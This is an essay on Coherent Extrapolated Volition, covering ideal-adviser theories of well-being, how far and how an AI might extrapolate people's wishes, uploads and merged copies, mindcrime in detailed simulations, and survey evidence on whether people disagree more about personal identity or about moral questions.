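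The philosopher David Enoch objects that this correction needs a justification. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. But if things are good for Fred because he wishes for them, there seems to be no correct answer for a better-informed Fred to get closer to. Sobel replies that information shows Fred what his options would be like. Similarly, people who test ice cream might clean their palates between flavours without any idea of which flavour ought to win.

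That is a good defence of "knew more" but a weaker one of extra neurons, which might change Fred's tastes instead of helping him see more clearly what he is choosing between.

### Sobel's objections

Sobel had earlier argued, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that these accounts are unworkable. In their post, crazy88 and a co-author set out four objections from that paper and ask whether they also apply to CEV.

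One is that Fred has too many advisers. His outlook changes over his life, so the informed version of Fred at 20 may disagree with the informed version of Fred at 70. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to weigh their wishes against each other.

Sobel argues that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave us unable to judge another fairly. Suppose Fred+ has to advise Fred on whether to become a hermit or raise six children. If he tries being a hermit first, he may come to family life with a hermit's tastes. The most promising solution is for Fred+ to live one life, forget it, live the other, and then get both sets of memories back. But suddenly remembering forty years of solitude, as someone who also remembers raising six children, is very different from having lived those years, so Fred+ may still misjudge both lives.

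Sobel adds that the whole process might drive Fred+ mad. We could insist on an adviser who stays sane, but anyone who could live through thousands of lives and stay sane might be too unlike Fred to speak for him.

The last objection is that Fred+ might decide Fred would be better off dead. He could see Fred's life as we might see our own after a serious brain injury, and judge it by what he had lost rather than by how good it still was.

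The post answers most of this with a parliament. The AI models many versions of Fred, starting from different ages and developing along different paths. Some of them vote and trade with one another, and a further method combines their voices. Nobody needs amnesia because each version lives only one life. The post acknowledges that no member could compare his own life with all the others. If most of Fred's possible lives would drive him insane, choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". A commenter asks why a parliament should settle disputes inside one person when people don't accept one as the final answer to disputes between persons.

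The parliament doesn't clearly help with the adviser who wants Fred dead. Yudkowsky suggests in the comments that this adviser has a common human bias. People typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, which makes their preferences inconsistent, so the AI has to remove the effect anyway. The adviser would then stop treating Fred's life as a loss compared with its own, and could see that Fred would enjoy having his life improved. Another commenter argues more simply that Fred+ shouldn't recommend death if the AI already knows how to turn Fred into Fred+.

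Yudkowsky also doubts that an adviser has to share the feelings of everyone it considers. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want the AI to count that as a reason to give him any. He would prefer his present values to judge the experiences he might have. This seems right for heroin, but parenthood also changes what people value, and a childless Fred might not want his present values to settle whether parenthood is worthwhile.

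The post also points out that philosophers and programmers need different things from an ideal adviser. A theory of what "good for Fred" means has to give a plausible answer in every case, but an AI only has to estimate what is good for him accurately enough to make a decent start. This lower standard helps if there is a definite answer to estimate, but it helps less on Arbital's view, which identifies what is right with what people's brains would want after extrapolation. If the extrapolation is ambiguous, so is what the AI is trying to estimate.

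### Whether Fred should listen

Even a sane adviser who could compare every possible life might not be someone Fred should obey. Norlin (1995) explains an argument for this in a review of a paper Connie Rosati published that year. In the example, a woman freely points out her friends' failings. Her ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, and that empathy may make it want her to be gentler. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what it wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would.

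Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves the chooser's tastes unchanged. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that it had no personality of its own, and then it couldn't prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

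Philosophers have answered the point about authority in several ways:

- Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. If the adviser knows just what the woman herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account.
- Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that people's ideals are part of their motives, even when the two conflict. If the woman wishes she were kinder, an adviser who tells her to be kinder is speaking for something in her.
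- Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, defends the adviser as a source of reasons for action, because its advice depends so heavily on the psychology of the actual person.
- Sarch (2010) rejects the assumption behind the objection, which is that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He finds that none of Rosati's five arguments for this assumption succeeds.

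Beaulieu's reply fits CEV well, since "the people we wished we were" describes an ideal. But it doesn't cover a woman who is perfectly happy to be blunt. Sarch's reply would cover her too, but if something can be good for her that she could never care about, an AI that provides it may be doing her good, though it is harder to claim that the AI is following *her* volition.

### How far to extrapolate

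Norlin's limit resembles a rule that Yudkowsky proposes for ordinary life. He says a friend helping Fred shouldn't extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. We make exceptions, as parents do with children, but we should allow few of them, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives.

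Yudkowsky doesn't hold the AI to this rule, because he wants it to find out which of our normal practices will one day horrify us, as slavery now does. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A defender of slavery might have heard all the arguments against it and still supported it. If the AI extrapolated him no further than that, it would keep slavery, but if it continued, it might reach a being whose reasons no living person could follow. Yudkowsky's compromise lets distant selves forbid things more easily than command them. This limits the damage a mistaken self can do, but the AI still has to decide when a self is too distant.

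Another approach is to judge how a person changed rather than how much. Carlsmith considers a test for telling insight from brainwashing, which asks whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message. If a speaker could have convinced Fred of anything, Fred's new opinion isn't worth much. But the test would wrongly discount love of one's home town, since most people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. It may also be too lenient. Carlsmith worries that some ideas could take over a mind because of their content, and the test would not rule these out.

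The AI could also describe several informed Freds and let the actual Fred choose which one to trust. If Fred loves nature, he might become a marine biologist, a banker who funds clean energy or a violent saboteur, and each version might be content with his own life and appalled by one of the others. Letting Fred choose respects his authority, but he is the least informed of them, and the AI extrapolated him because he might choose badly.

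### A thousand years of thought in one year

An upload of Fred that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would get a year to think in just under nine hours. If the AI also sped up everything around him, he wouldn't notice any difference. He would come out changed about as much as anyone changes in a year. People who deny that an upload could be Fred would deny it here too, but the speed gives them no extra reason to.

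If Fred runs for a whole calendar year, he has a thousand years to think. Suppose, for illustration, that each year he keeps 99 per cent of the memories and attachments that remain from his original self. After 50 years he has about 61 per cent of them, and after 1,000 years about 0.004 per cent. Each year is still closely connected to the next, so some psychological accounts of identity would count him as Fred throughout. But we usually trust our future selves because they care about roughly what we care about, and he would have almost none of the original Fred's attachments left.

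The calculation may be too pessimistic. People retain what matters to them better than they remember trivial details, and an upload could keep perfect records. It could even prevent itself from changing certain values, though it would then lose the chance to discover that those values were mistaken.

Fred would also have trouble finding company if the world outside didn't speed up. A remark that takes a friend four seconds to say would last more than an hour for him, so he would have to spend most of the thousand years alone or with other fast minds.

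### A thousand copies who merge

The AI could also get a thousand years of thinking by running a thousand copies of Fred for one year each. No copy would drift far from the original. Some problems would take longer than a year, though, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a tenth of a thousand-year problem has to be done in sequence, a thousand copies working together would still need just over a hundred years.

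How closely the merged Fred resembles one person who has thought for a long time depends a lot on how the copies divided the work. If each studied a different subject, he might remember a thousand courses of study and weigh them up himself, which is fairly close. The resemblance is weaker if the copies have come to different conclusions. For example, three copies might agree that fishing is wrong exactly when both of the other statements in the table are true.

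| | Fish feel pain | Hurting animals for food is wrong | Fishing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Fred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second Fred | Yes | No | No |
| Third Fred | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each Fred's views are consistent, but the views held by the majority contradict one another. If the AI builds the merged Fred from the majority's reasons, he will conclude that fishing is wrong, although two of the three Freds thought it wasn't. If it builds him from their conclusions, he will approve of fishing while accepting two statements that together imply it is wrong.

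The copies could talk before they merge. If the second Fred hears the first one's reasons and changes his mind, they are doing together what one person does when he thinks something over. If nobody changes his mind and they agree to fish only in summer, they have struck a bargain, and merging the copies doesn't turn it into a conclusion. The parliament of Freds allows voting and trading, so at least some of its results will be compromises, even if all the copies share a single vote in the wider count.

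We couldn't tell which of these happened by asking the merged Fred. He might remember agreeing with everything he now believes, but the AI would have written those memories when it merged him.

### Being Fred and speaking for Fred

Suppose that after a thousand years, the fast upload wants Fred's people to give up fishing. It is a question of fact whether he would reach that view, and whether he would still reach it if he learned the same things in a different order. These questions may be far too hard for us, but someone with better models of Fred could answer them. Sobel's fear that an adviser would go mad also concerns a question of fact, and his claim that some lives can be judged only from inside is mostly factual too.

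Whether the upload is Fred is a question of identity that a complete record of what happened in his mind might not settle. It is a different question from whether Fred should follow the upload's advice, which is about value.

Whether the extrapolated person is still the same person doesn't settle whether their views should count. If Steve drugs Fred until Fred enjoys being cheated, the man who enjoys it is still Fred, but we shouldn't take his approval seriously. Fred also has good reason to listen to a doctor about his broken leg, even though she is a different person. Carlsmith similarly doubts that the galaxy-brained version of himself needs to *be* him to matter, and suggests that some looser psychological connection might be enough.

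So the programmers could perhaps leave the identity question unanswered, but they would have to assume an answer to the question of authority whenever they chose what to teach Fred, in what order and with how many extra neurons. Rosati's chocolate-hater and Sobel's quarrelling advisers both raise the question of authority, and more facts about Fred wouldn't be enough to settle either case.

### Extrapolating a language model

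In a 2025–2026 forum exchange, participants argued about extrapolating a mind that isn't human. One said he would probably choose the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, over that of an average human, though it would be a close call. A critic replied that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way. The critic thought that Claude 3 Opus plays a character with good values, but that nothing in whatever is playing the character would grow into those values with more knowledge and options. Extrapolating it, in the critic's view, might produce a being that wanted only as much pleasure as possible.

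The first participant answered that it depended on the set-up. If the model deferred to a reasonable extrapolation of human wishes, for instance, it would be unclear whether the result was the model's volition or humanity's. Someone else asked whether, in that case, a rock with "just ask" and the participant's name written on it would be even better. The first participant accepted that if a rock could have an extrapolated volition, that would be it.

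The critic similarly thought that, with a generous enough extrapolation procedure, one could match humanity's result by adding 30 bits to Claude 3 Opus, meaning roughly "go and do humanity's CEV", or 31 bits to GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. Thirty bits can pick one item out of about a billion. That could be enough to point to human values but is too little to describe them, so the procedure would have to supply nearly all of their content in both cases.

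Another participant thought much would depend on whether the procedure went by what a mind says and does or by its underlying dispositions. A model that learned from human writing might reach the same result as a human under the first method and a very different one under the second. Research could help resolve disagreements about what today's models are like inside, but the programmers would still have to decide which method to use.

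The same doubt applies to Fred. If the extrapolated Fred turns out wise and generous, the wisdom may have come from Fred, or from whoever decided what to teach him and which neurons to add. One test would be to extrapolate each of a hundred people by ten reasonable methods. If the answers varied mainly by person, they would probably reflect the people, and if they varied mainly by method, they would reflect the programmers. If all thousand answers agreed, that would be encouraging, unless the same methods also produced that answer from a rock, which would suggest that it came from the methods.

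## What "had grown up farther together" requires

So far the AI has mostly improved people like Fred one at a time. But people pick up many of their values from one another, so Fred would probably want different things if he spent fifty years thinking alone than if he spent them among friends, rivals and children.

Yudkowsky would model people's dealings with one another both to make the extrapolation more realistic and to include the social forces that make people nicer. These aims can conflict, because a realistic model of the next fifty years would contain feuds, advertising and war propaganda as well as friendship and good teaching. Leaving out the bad influences might produce nicer people than humanity would really have become.

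He also thinks that loving wishes add up while hateful ones cancel out. In his example, the Catholics and Protestants of Belfast hate each other, so their wishes conflict, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so theirs reinforce each other. If growing up together spreads that kind of love, it will make humanity's wishes more coherent. Living near each other isn't enough to spread it, though, since those Catholics and Protestants grew up in the same city.

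A forum post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues that the clause only obscures the difficulty. People's ideals diverge widely, so the further the AI extrapolates, the harder it is to find agreement. One commenter would reverse the order, first working out what humanity coherently wants now and then extrapolating only that. But this might leave out wishes that few people have today, as it might once have left out the wish to end slavery when few people had it.

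### Choosing a shared history

The word "together" doesn't specify a history. To model people growing up in one another's company, someone has to make several choices:

- *Who meets whom.* If Fred met a new person every second for fifty years, without sleeping, he would meet about 1.6 billion people, or a fifth of humanity. So the AI has to choose his company. It could keep his present neighbours, pick strangers at random or introduce him to people who disagree with him.
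- *In what order.* Whoever speaks first at a village meeting may sway the others before anyone has heard the other side.
- *For how long.* Yudkowsky mentions fifty years as an example. By then, people who don't exist today would have grown up inside the model and influenced everyone else, although they aren't in the extrapolation base.
- *Under what institutions.* If the model keeps today's governments, schools and television companies, powerful people keep their influence over everyone's values, even if each person has one vote at the end. Giving everybody an equal hearing might be fairer, but no such society has ever existed.
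- *Which influences count as growth.* A sermon might be moral education to one listener and manipulation to another.

Some of these choices would remain even without the clause. Arbital's later summary has people "consider all the arguments", but the AI would still have to choose whose version of each argument they heard, and when.

Yudkowsky thinks social interaction is probably too complicated to predict exactly, though no more so than a single person's volition, and would have the AI work out a range of outcomes rather than a single history. How much the choices above matter depends on how wide that range is.

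### How much the first few people can matter

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested how far chance can shape a group's opinions. They recruited 4,581 people in the United States, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments. In each, they randomly assigned participants to one of ten separate "worlds" and asked them whether they agreed with up to 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, people answered one after another and could see which party had been more likely to agree so far, while people in the other two worlds couldn't see this.

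For 13 of the 20 statements in the first experiment, Democrats agreed more often than Republicans in some worlds and less often in others. The worlds should have turned out much alike if the parties' answers had reflected deep differences in values. When Macy and colleagues compared pairs of worlds with social influence, the parties had swapped sides 49 per cent of the time, about as often as chance would produce. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the parties was 29 percentage points with influence and about 10 without it. The first ten people's answers predicted the later gap fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect.

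An AI that modelled only one of these worlds would have found two parties with opposing views, and might have mistaken those views for lasting parts of what people want. If it had compared all eight, it would have found that many of the divisions arose by chance. This supports Yudkowsky's plan to work out a range of outcomes.

The second experiment is more encouraging. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose a likely reason for their party's position and then predict which party would agree more, with a chance to win $100. The correlation with the first ten answers fell to 0.42, and the opinions people gave without social influence became a better guide to the result. Thinking about the merits of a statement seems to have made the order of answers matter less.

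*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains when one of two options can keep an early lead. Let d be how much more often people would choose the more appealing option if both were equally popular, and let M be how much an option's share of new choices jumps when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If M is greater than d, the less appealing option can keep its lead permanently.

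Suppose a village is deciding whether to ban fishing. When support is even, 45 per cent of people choose the ban and 55 per cent choose fishing, so d is 10 percentage points. Suppose also that people care which side is ahead but not by how much, and that M is 20 points. Then 35 per cent choose the ban when it is behind and 55 per cent when it is ahead. If the ban gets a lucky early lead, it can stay ahead even though fishing is inherently more popular. The chance of this is at least 13 per cent, according to a formula in the paper. If M were only 4 points, a leading ban would attract 47 per cent of new choices and eventually lose its lead.

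Gelastopoulos and colleagues applied this test to three earlier experiments, including Macy's. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, but for only 5 of the other 26. In one experiment with seven questions, mostly about taste, the less appealing option never won, even when the experimenters gave it an artificial lead of about 110 to 10. So groups often correct a bad start. Macy's design made correction harder by showing people which party was ahead but not by how much.

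These studies can't show how idealised people would behave. Macy's participants answered questions they had thought little about and never discussed them with one another. People who knew more might copy less. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found a larger jump for geometry questions, which required expertise, than for visual puzzles, which anyone could judge. But fifty years of arguments from friends might influence people more than a line of coloured text about what a party thinks. The experiments show that order and grouping can change where a group ends up, but not how often they would after extrapolation.

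### Who decides what counts as growth

Yudkowsky writes that "our CEV may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating". Memetic dynamics are the ways ideas spread. For example, the AI needn't search for the most appealing trash-talk television show and predict what it would do to everyone's values. That is sensible, but the AI needs some rule about which influences to model before it can work out which ones our CEV would exclude.

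If the programmers wrote the rule themselves, they would be deciding which sermons and political speeches make people better. They could instead have the AI model every influence and let people judge those influences at the end, but people whom the television show had captured would approve of it.

It seems better to ask people as they are now. They didn't grow up in padded cells, and many can name influences that they regret. But a bigot might refuse to hear from the people he despises, and so lose his best chance of changing his mind. The AI could ask him again after every few simulated years, in case something else had made him less hostile. This would help some bigots, but a bigot's final views could still depend on what he had ruled out at the start.

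Bostrom and Shulman warn that important social values may be fragile when AI shapes culture or when governments use propaganda. They suggest that societies may have to deliberately preserve the conditions for stability and reflection. A modelled society might need the same protection, and its designers would have to decide what counts as good reflection.

### Infants, uploads and minds that were never children

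Yudkowsky's example of a six-month-old shows how much of growing up can come from outside the person, since the infant's own mind contains no plan to become an adult. An AI that started from the infant's volition alone would consider the parents' hopes only if something in that volition called for it, so it might never let the infant become an adult.

To Yudkowsky, letting infants go their own way seems like "following philosophy off a cliff", but he isn't certain, and he imagines people in the thirty-second century saying that they should. Another possibility is to define a range of acceptable minds and require everyone outside that range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to be next. He raises the same problem for people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who may no longer have wishes complex enough to include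 what others would call rescue.

"Grown up together" brings the parents into the model but doesn't specify how they should raise the child. If Fred's people raised an infant, it would learn a different language, and probably different morals, than if a family in London raised it. Since an infant has few wishes of its own, its share of influence would largely reflect the views of whoever raised it in the model. Its actual family is the obvious choice, though parents with several infants would then shape several extra votes.

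An upload of the adult Fred has already had a childhood, or at least remembers one, but there is no usual course for the rest of its life. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could reproduce so quickly that population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime. The upload might therefore live mainly among its own copies. Fifty years of that could resemble the padded cell, even though the upload would have company.

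For an artificial mind that was never a child, the makers supply the equivalents of both genes and upbringing. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related idea, a being's potential, which some philosophers think can raise its moral status. They say this potential depends partly on what would happen by default, so a boulder wouldn't have it even if somebody had the technology to turn the boulder into a superintelligence.

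This works quite well for babies, because people normally raise them to be adults. But an artificial mind's default development may depend on its owner, and Bostrom and Shulman note that companies and states may lack a parent's sympathy. If a company planned to make the mind more obedient every year, the usual course would lead to perfect obedience. The programmers could instead ask what the mind would want after a good upbringing, but then they would have to define a good upbringing.

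### When a model of a person is a person

Predicting how people would change one another over decades could require very detailed models of them, and an AI's model of a human might become conscious. The introduction to Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how by comparing models of an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the aeroplane's shape, mass and engine power, while engineers need one that simulates the air flowing over its wings. Similarly, as an AI's model gets better at predicting a human, its calculations may come to resemble the human's own thinking.

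Arbital's *Mindcrime* takes its title from Bostrom's term for harm that an AI does inside its own computations. In an example on LessWrong, an AI makes conscious simulations of people to predict their behaviour, puts them through the situations it is testing and then discards them. *Mindcrime* adds that a simulated Fred could be a person without being the same person as Fred. The simulated Fred would then have his own interests, as well as being evidence of what Fred would want.

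Simulating eight billion people for fifty years would involve 400 billion years of life, including the usual illness and grief. Simulating a thousand histories would make it 400 trillion. Running the simulation faster wouldn't reduce the amount of experience if, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, that depends on how much time passes for the simulated mind. They would allow a contented digital actor to play someone who suffers, provided the acting doesn't create a character who really suffers. Perhaps an AI could similarly predict grief without anyone in the model grieving.

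Yudkowsky hopes to avoid creating people by using approximate predictions, much as he can imagine people without creating them. The more obvious a need is, the more likely people's extrapolated wishes are to agree about it, so a crude model might suffice for what he calls "emergency first aid". The experiments on early majorities fit this view, since an early lead rarely lasts when one option is much more appealing. But if ten people can change the result, the AI may need a good deal of information about those ten, or have to leave the question open.

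A ban on sentient simulations could still produce the bias that Yudkowsky worries about. Suppose people would need decades of examining their own experience before concluding that detailed simulations are conscious. A model simple enough to be safe might leave out that examination and predict that people would see nothing wrong with such simulations. The procedure that replaced the first version might then allow such simulations.

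According to Arbital, if we ask an AI what we would say about personhood after thinking for a thousand years, it may create people while working out the answer. We would therefore need the answer before we could safely ask the question. One proposed solution is a "nonperson predicate", a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test can be overcautious, but it must never clear a program that is a person. It must also clear some models good enough to predict human beings, and an AI looking for the best permitted model might well choose one cleared by mistake. A commenter adds that the test itself might create a person while examining a program.

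Another commenter thinks the problem is manageable because an AI wouldn't need to understand Yudkowsky very well to know that he would object to a full simulation of himself, and it could avoid or ask about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky replies that predicting his judgements well enough might itself involve simulating trillions of versions of him. The commenter seems right about the most obvious cases, but a detailed model of people growing up together might contain almost only doubtful ones.

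Arbital also discusses allowing a small number of simulated people, as long as the AI keeps them happy, or at least free from suffering, and stores them instead of deleting them. That would be kinder, but it could also bias the extrapolation, because people who had never suffered might not want what the rest of us would.

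## How much people disagree about personal identity compared with moral questions

Many of the choices in defining CEV depend on whether a copy, an upload or a much-changed version of someone is still the same person. If people disagree about that as much as they disagree about eating meat or capital punishment, CEV's definitions are about as contested as the moral questions it was meant to postpone. Surveys can partly test whether they do.

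### Philosophers on survival and on morality

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Everyone got 40 main questions. Each of 60 additional questions went to a random sixth of the participants, and the others could choose to answer it. The questions about uploading, genetic engineering, capital punishment and abortion were additional ones, and each got between 1,000 and 1,150 answers.

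The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The last column measures division as the chance that two people picked at random from those who took a side disagree. If a share p of them are on one side, that chance is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 per cent.

| Question | Answers (%) | Other (%) | Chance that two disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that rebuilds you from new matter | Death 40.1, survival 35.2 | 24.8 | 50 |
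| Replacing your brain with a digital emulation | Death 54.2, survival 27.5 | 18.4 | 45 |
| Eating animals | Permissible 48.0, impermissible 44.9 | 9.9 | 50 |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five people | Don't push 56.0, push 22.0 | 22.0 | 40 |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64.2, impermissible 19.5 | 16.1 | 36 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1, permissible 17.7 | 7.1 | 31 |
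| Turning a trolley away from five people and towards one | Turn it 63.4, don't 13.3 | 23.4 | 29 |
| Entering a machine that gives you any experiences you like | No 76.9, yes 13.3 | 9.7 | 25 |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible 81.7, impermissible 13.1 | 5.4 | 24 |
| Theories of personal identity | Psychological 43.7, biological 19.1, further-fact 14.9 | 26.6 | 58 |
| Moral theories | Virtue ethics 37.0, deontology 32.1, consequentialism 30.6 | 18.2 | 66 |

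(Some rows add up to more than 100 because people could endorse several answers. With three theories to choose from, the chance of disagreement can reach 67 per cent. For those two rows, the last column includes only philosophers who chose a single theory.)

On particular cases, philosophers are more divided about survival than about most of these moral questions. The exception is eating animals, which splits them as evenly as the teletransporter does. On general theories, they are more divided about morality. They split almost as evenly as possible among moral theories, while the psychological account of personal identity has a clear lead over its rivals.

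That lead would be less useful to CEV's programmers than it looks. Although 44 per cent of philosophers support the psychological account, only 28 per cent think that someone whose brain was replaced by an emulation would survive. Many of the account's supporters presumably think that an emulation isn't the right kind of continuation. The correlation between holding the psychological account and believing that people survive uploading is only 0.36, so programmers who agreed on a theory of identity might still have to argue about each case.

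The low response rate doesn't seem to have distorted these figures much. When Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the results for gender and field of study, few changed by more than three percentage points. They acknowledge there may be other biases they couldn't measure.

A bigger problem is that philosophers aren't typical of humanity. In the same survey, 53 per cent favoured socialism and 30 per cent capitalism. They may also be unusually united about abortion and capital punishment, in which case a worldwide survey would find more moral disagreement than the table shows. Their level of disagreement about teletransporters could equally be unusual.

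### One man on two planets

Derek Parfit wrote that if one person seemed to have two bodies, which could live at opposite ends of the earth, it would be "intolerable" to deny that the two were different people. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested whether members of the public agree, using six online experiments about duplication with between 100 and 154 US residents each.

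In Weaver and Turri's first experiment, participants read about a man called Derek, who has a teletransporter at home on Earth. In one version, read by half of them, he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and a man steps out there and she hugs him. In the other version, he also wants to visit his mother on Mars, and a man steps out on each planet at the same moment. Of the 50 people who read the second version, 70 per cent said the best description was that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. When then asked where Derek was, 56 per cent ticked both planets.

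The other five experiments tried to make this answer go away:

- Surgeons put each half of Derek's brain into a different new body. The share who said he hugged both women was 73 per cent, though only 51 per cent placed him in both rooms.
- Derek fetches clothes or children from two planets, and nobody in the story greets him as Derek. Here 78 per cent said he fetched both.
- The two men stay on their planets for a second, an hour or a week before returning. The length of the stay made no significant difference, and 80 per cent said Derek did both errands.
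- Over a week, one man gains five pounds and the other either gains or loses five. Again there was no significant difference, and the overall figure was 77 per cent.
- A much shorter story gives the exact time of each event, in case people had been confused. The figure was 70 per cent.

So most participants were willing to say that one person was in two places at once. This conflicts with the popular philosophical rule that Fred survives only if exactly one person inherits his mind. The participants' view might also favour giving Fred and his copies one shared vote, since on this view they are one person.

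But Weaver and Turri didn't ask about votes, and their participants might have answered differently about copies who had spent a century apart instead of a week. The groups were also small. With 50 people, a result of 56 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the first experiment doesn't establish that most Americans would place Derek on both planets.

The phrase "same person" is also ambiguous. *One—But Not the Same* describes a man at several stages of his life and suggests that, in one ordinary sense of the phrase, he might not be the "same person" in old age as in boyhood, though he is one individual throughout. It lists Weaver and Turri's work among the studies for which this matters. Some of their participants may have meant only that each man had Derek's character and memories and was as good a husband or son as Derek had been, and they could have meant that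 while still counting two men.

The public may also be less divided than philosophers about ordinary teletransportation. Among participants who read about Derek's single trip to Venus, 86 per cent said he hugged his wife, whereas 35 per cent of philosophers thought people would survive a teletransporter. The wording probably explains part of this gap. The philosophers' question specified new matter and offered a choice between survival and death, while Weaver and Turri's participants read about a wife who was happy to see her husband.

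### Why people object to uploading

People can also disagree about uploading even when they agree that the person survives. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 participants in total for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*. In their story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

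In one study, 160 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland, read that the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination had no significant effect on whether they approved. Approval depended more on their interests and moral outlook. In both this study and an earlier one with 268 Americans, science fiction fans were more likely to approve, and people who valued purity were more likely to condemn the scientist. Across the project, Laakasuo and colleagues also found more approval among people who were anxious about death and less among those easily disgusted by sexual matters.

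Laakasuo told PsyPost in 2021 that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but couldn't explain it (*The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*). A later survey of 1,007 people by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues linked approval of mind upload to people's sense of meaning in life and their beliefs about an afterlife (*Would you exchange your soul for immortality*).

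These studies can't show how much people disagree about identity, because participants read that the scientist wakes up. But they show that attitudes to uploading depend partly on feelings that an argument about identity might not change. An AI extrapolating the volition of someone who finds uploading disgusting would have to decide whether the disgust is a mistake to correct or one of the person's values, which is also a moral question.

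### What a split of opinion leaves out

None of these figures measures disagreement about what CEV's programmers would have to decide, which is how much weight to give an upload or a copy. Two philosophers who disagree about whether Fred would survive uploading could both give the upload one vote if his body were gone. Two people who agree that Derek is on both planets might still disagree about whether he should get a vote on each.

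Bourget and Chalmers also asked which beings are conscious, a question closer to that of whose wishes should count. Of the philosophers surveyed, 39 per cent accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 27 per cent rejected it. 84 per cent accepted that newborn babies are conscious, and 65 per cent accepted that fish are. But being conscious isn't the same as deserving an equal vote, and most people who think fish are conscious would probably agree.

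Opinions might also change once copying is real. Hardly anyone answering these surveys had a stake in the answer, whereas Fred's neighbours would lose most of their influence if each of his 200 copies had a vote. Familiarity could instead make uploads seem ordinary. The science fiction fans' approval is weak evidence for this, since people who already like the idea of uploading may be more likely to read science fiction.

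A split in opinion also doesn't show whether more information would end it. The philosophers' disagreements are hard to attribute to ignorance, because many of them have heard the main arguments. And 70 per cent of philosophers accept that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, which suggests they wouldn't expect extrapolation to settle everything. But none of them has had the extra time or mental capacity that extrapolation would add, such as a thousand years to think or more neurons.

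### Whether learning brings people closer together

CEV depends less on what people think today than on what they would think after learning more. If extrapolation led people to agree about personal identity, their disagreement today wouldn't matter much. If it led them to agree about morality but not about identity, defining CEV's terms would be a bigger obstacle than the moral questions.

The PhilPapers data allow two indirect tests. One compares specialists with other philosophers, assuming that specialists know the arguments better. The percentages in this table leave out people who gave some other answer.

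| Answer | Specialists' field | Specialists (%) | Other philosophers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identity is psychological | Metaphysics | 52 | 62 |
| People survive uploading | Philosophy of mind | 39 | 32 |
| Turn the trolley | Normative ethics | 88 | 82 |
| Push the man off the footbridge | Normative ethics | 24 | 29 |
| Enter the experience machine | Value theory | 13 | 16 |
| Eating animals is permissible | Applied ethics | 41 | 55 |

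Specialists are closer to an even split on both identity questions and closer to agreement on the moral ones. On eating animals, the majority also changes sides. If studying a subject caused these differences, learning more would increase disagreement about identity and reduce it about morality, which would be a problem for CEV.

The differences may have another cause, though, because people choose what to study partly based on what they already believe. The clearest sign is in the philosophy of religion, where 78 per cent of specialists believe in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. It seems more likely that believers take up the subject than that studying it converts so many atheists. Bourget and Chalmers say their data don't show whether philosophers' views influence their choice of specialty or the reverse. Most of the differences on identity and morality are also small,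 and they list no significant difference on the teletransporter, abortion or capital punishment.

The other test follows philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. The share who thought they would survive the teletransporter fell from 39.5 to 35.9 per cent, while the share who thought they would die rose from 32.9 to 33.8, making the split slightly more even. The split on the trolley problem also became more even, as support for turning the trolley fell from 74.8 to 67.4 per cent and opposition rose from 6.2 to 10.7. After eleven more years of professional thinking, these philosophers were no closer to agreement on either question. Some of them may have changed their minds in opposite directions, which wouldn't show in the totals.

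Moral answers may also be less stable than they look. Support for turning the trolley differed by about 12 points depending on whether people saw the footbridge question first or second. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant order effect between the questions on personal identity and the teletransporter. So the order of Fred's lessons might matter at least as much for his moral views as for his views on identity.

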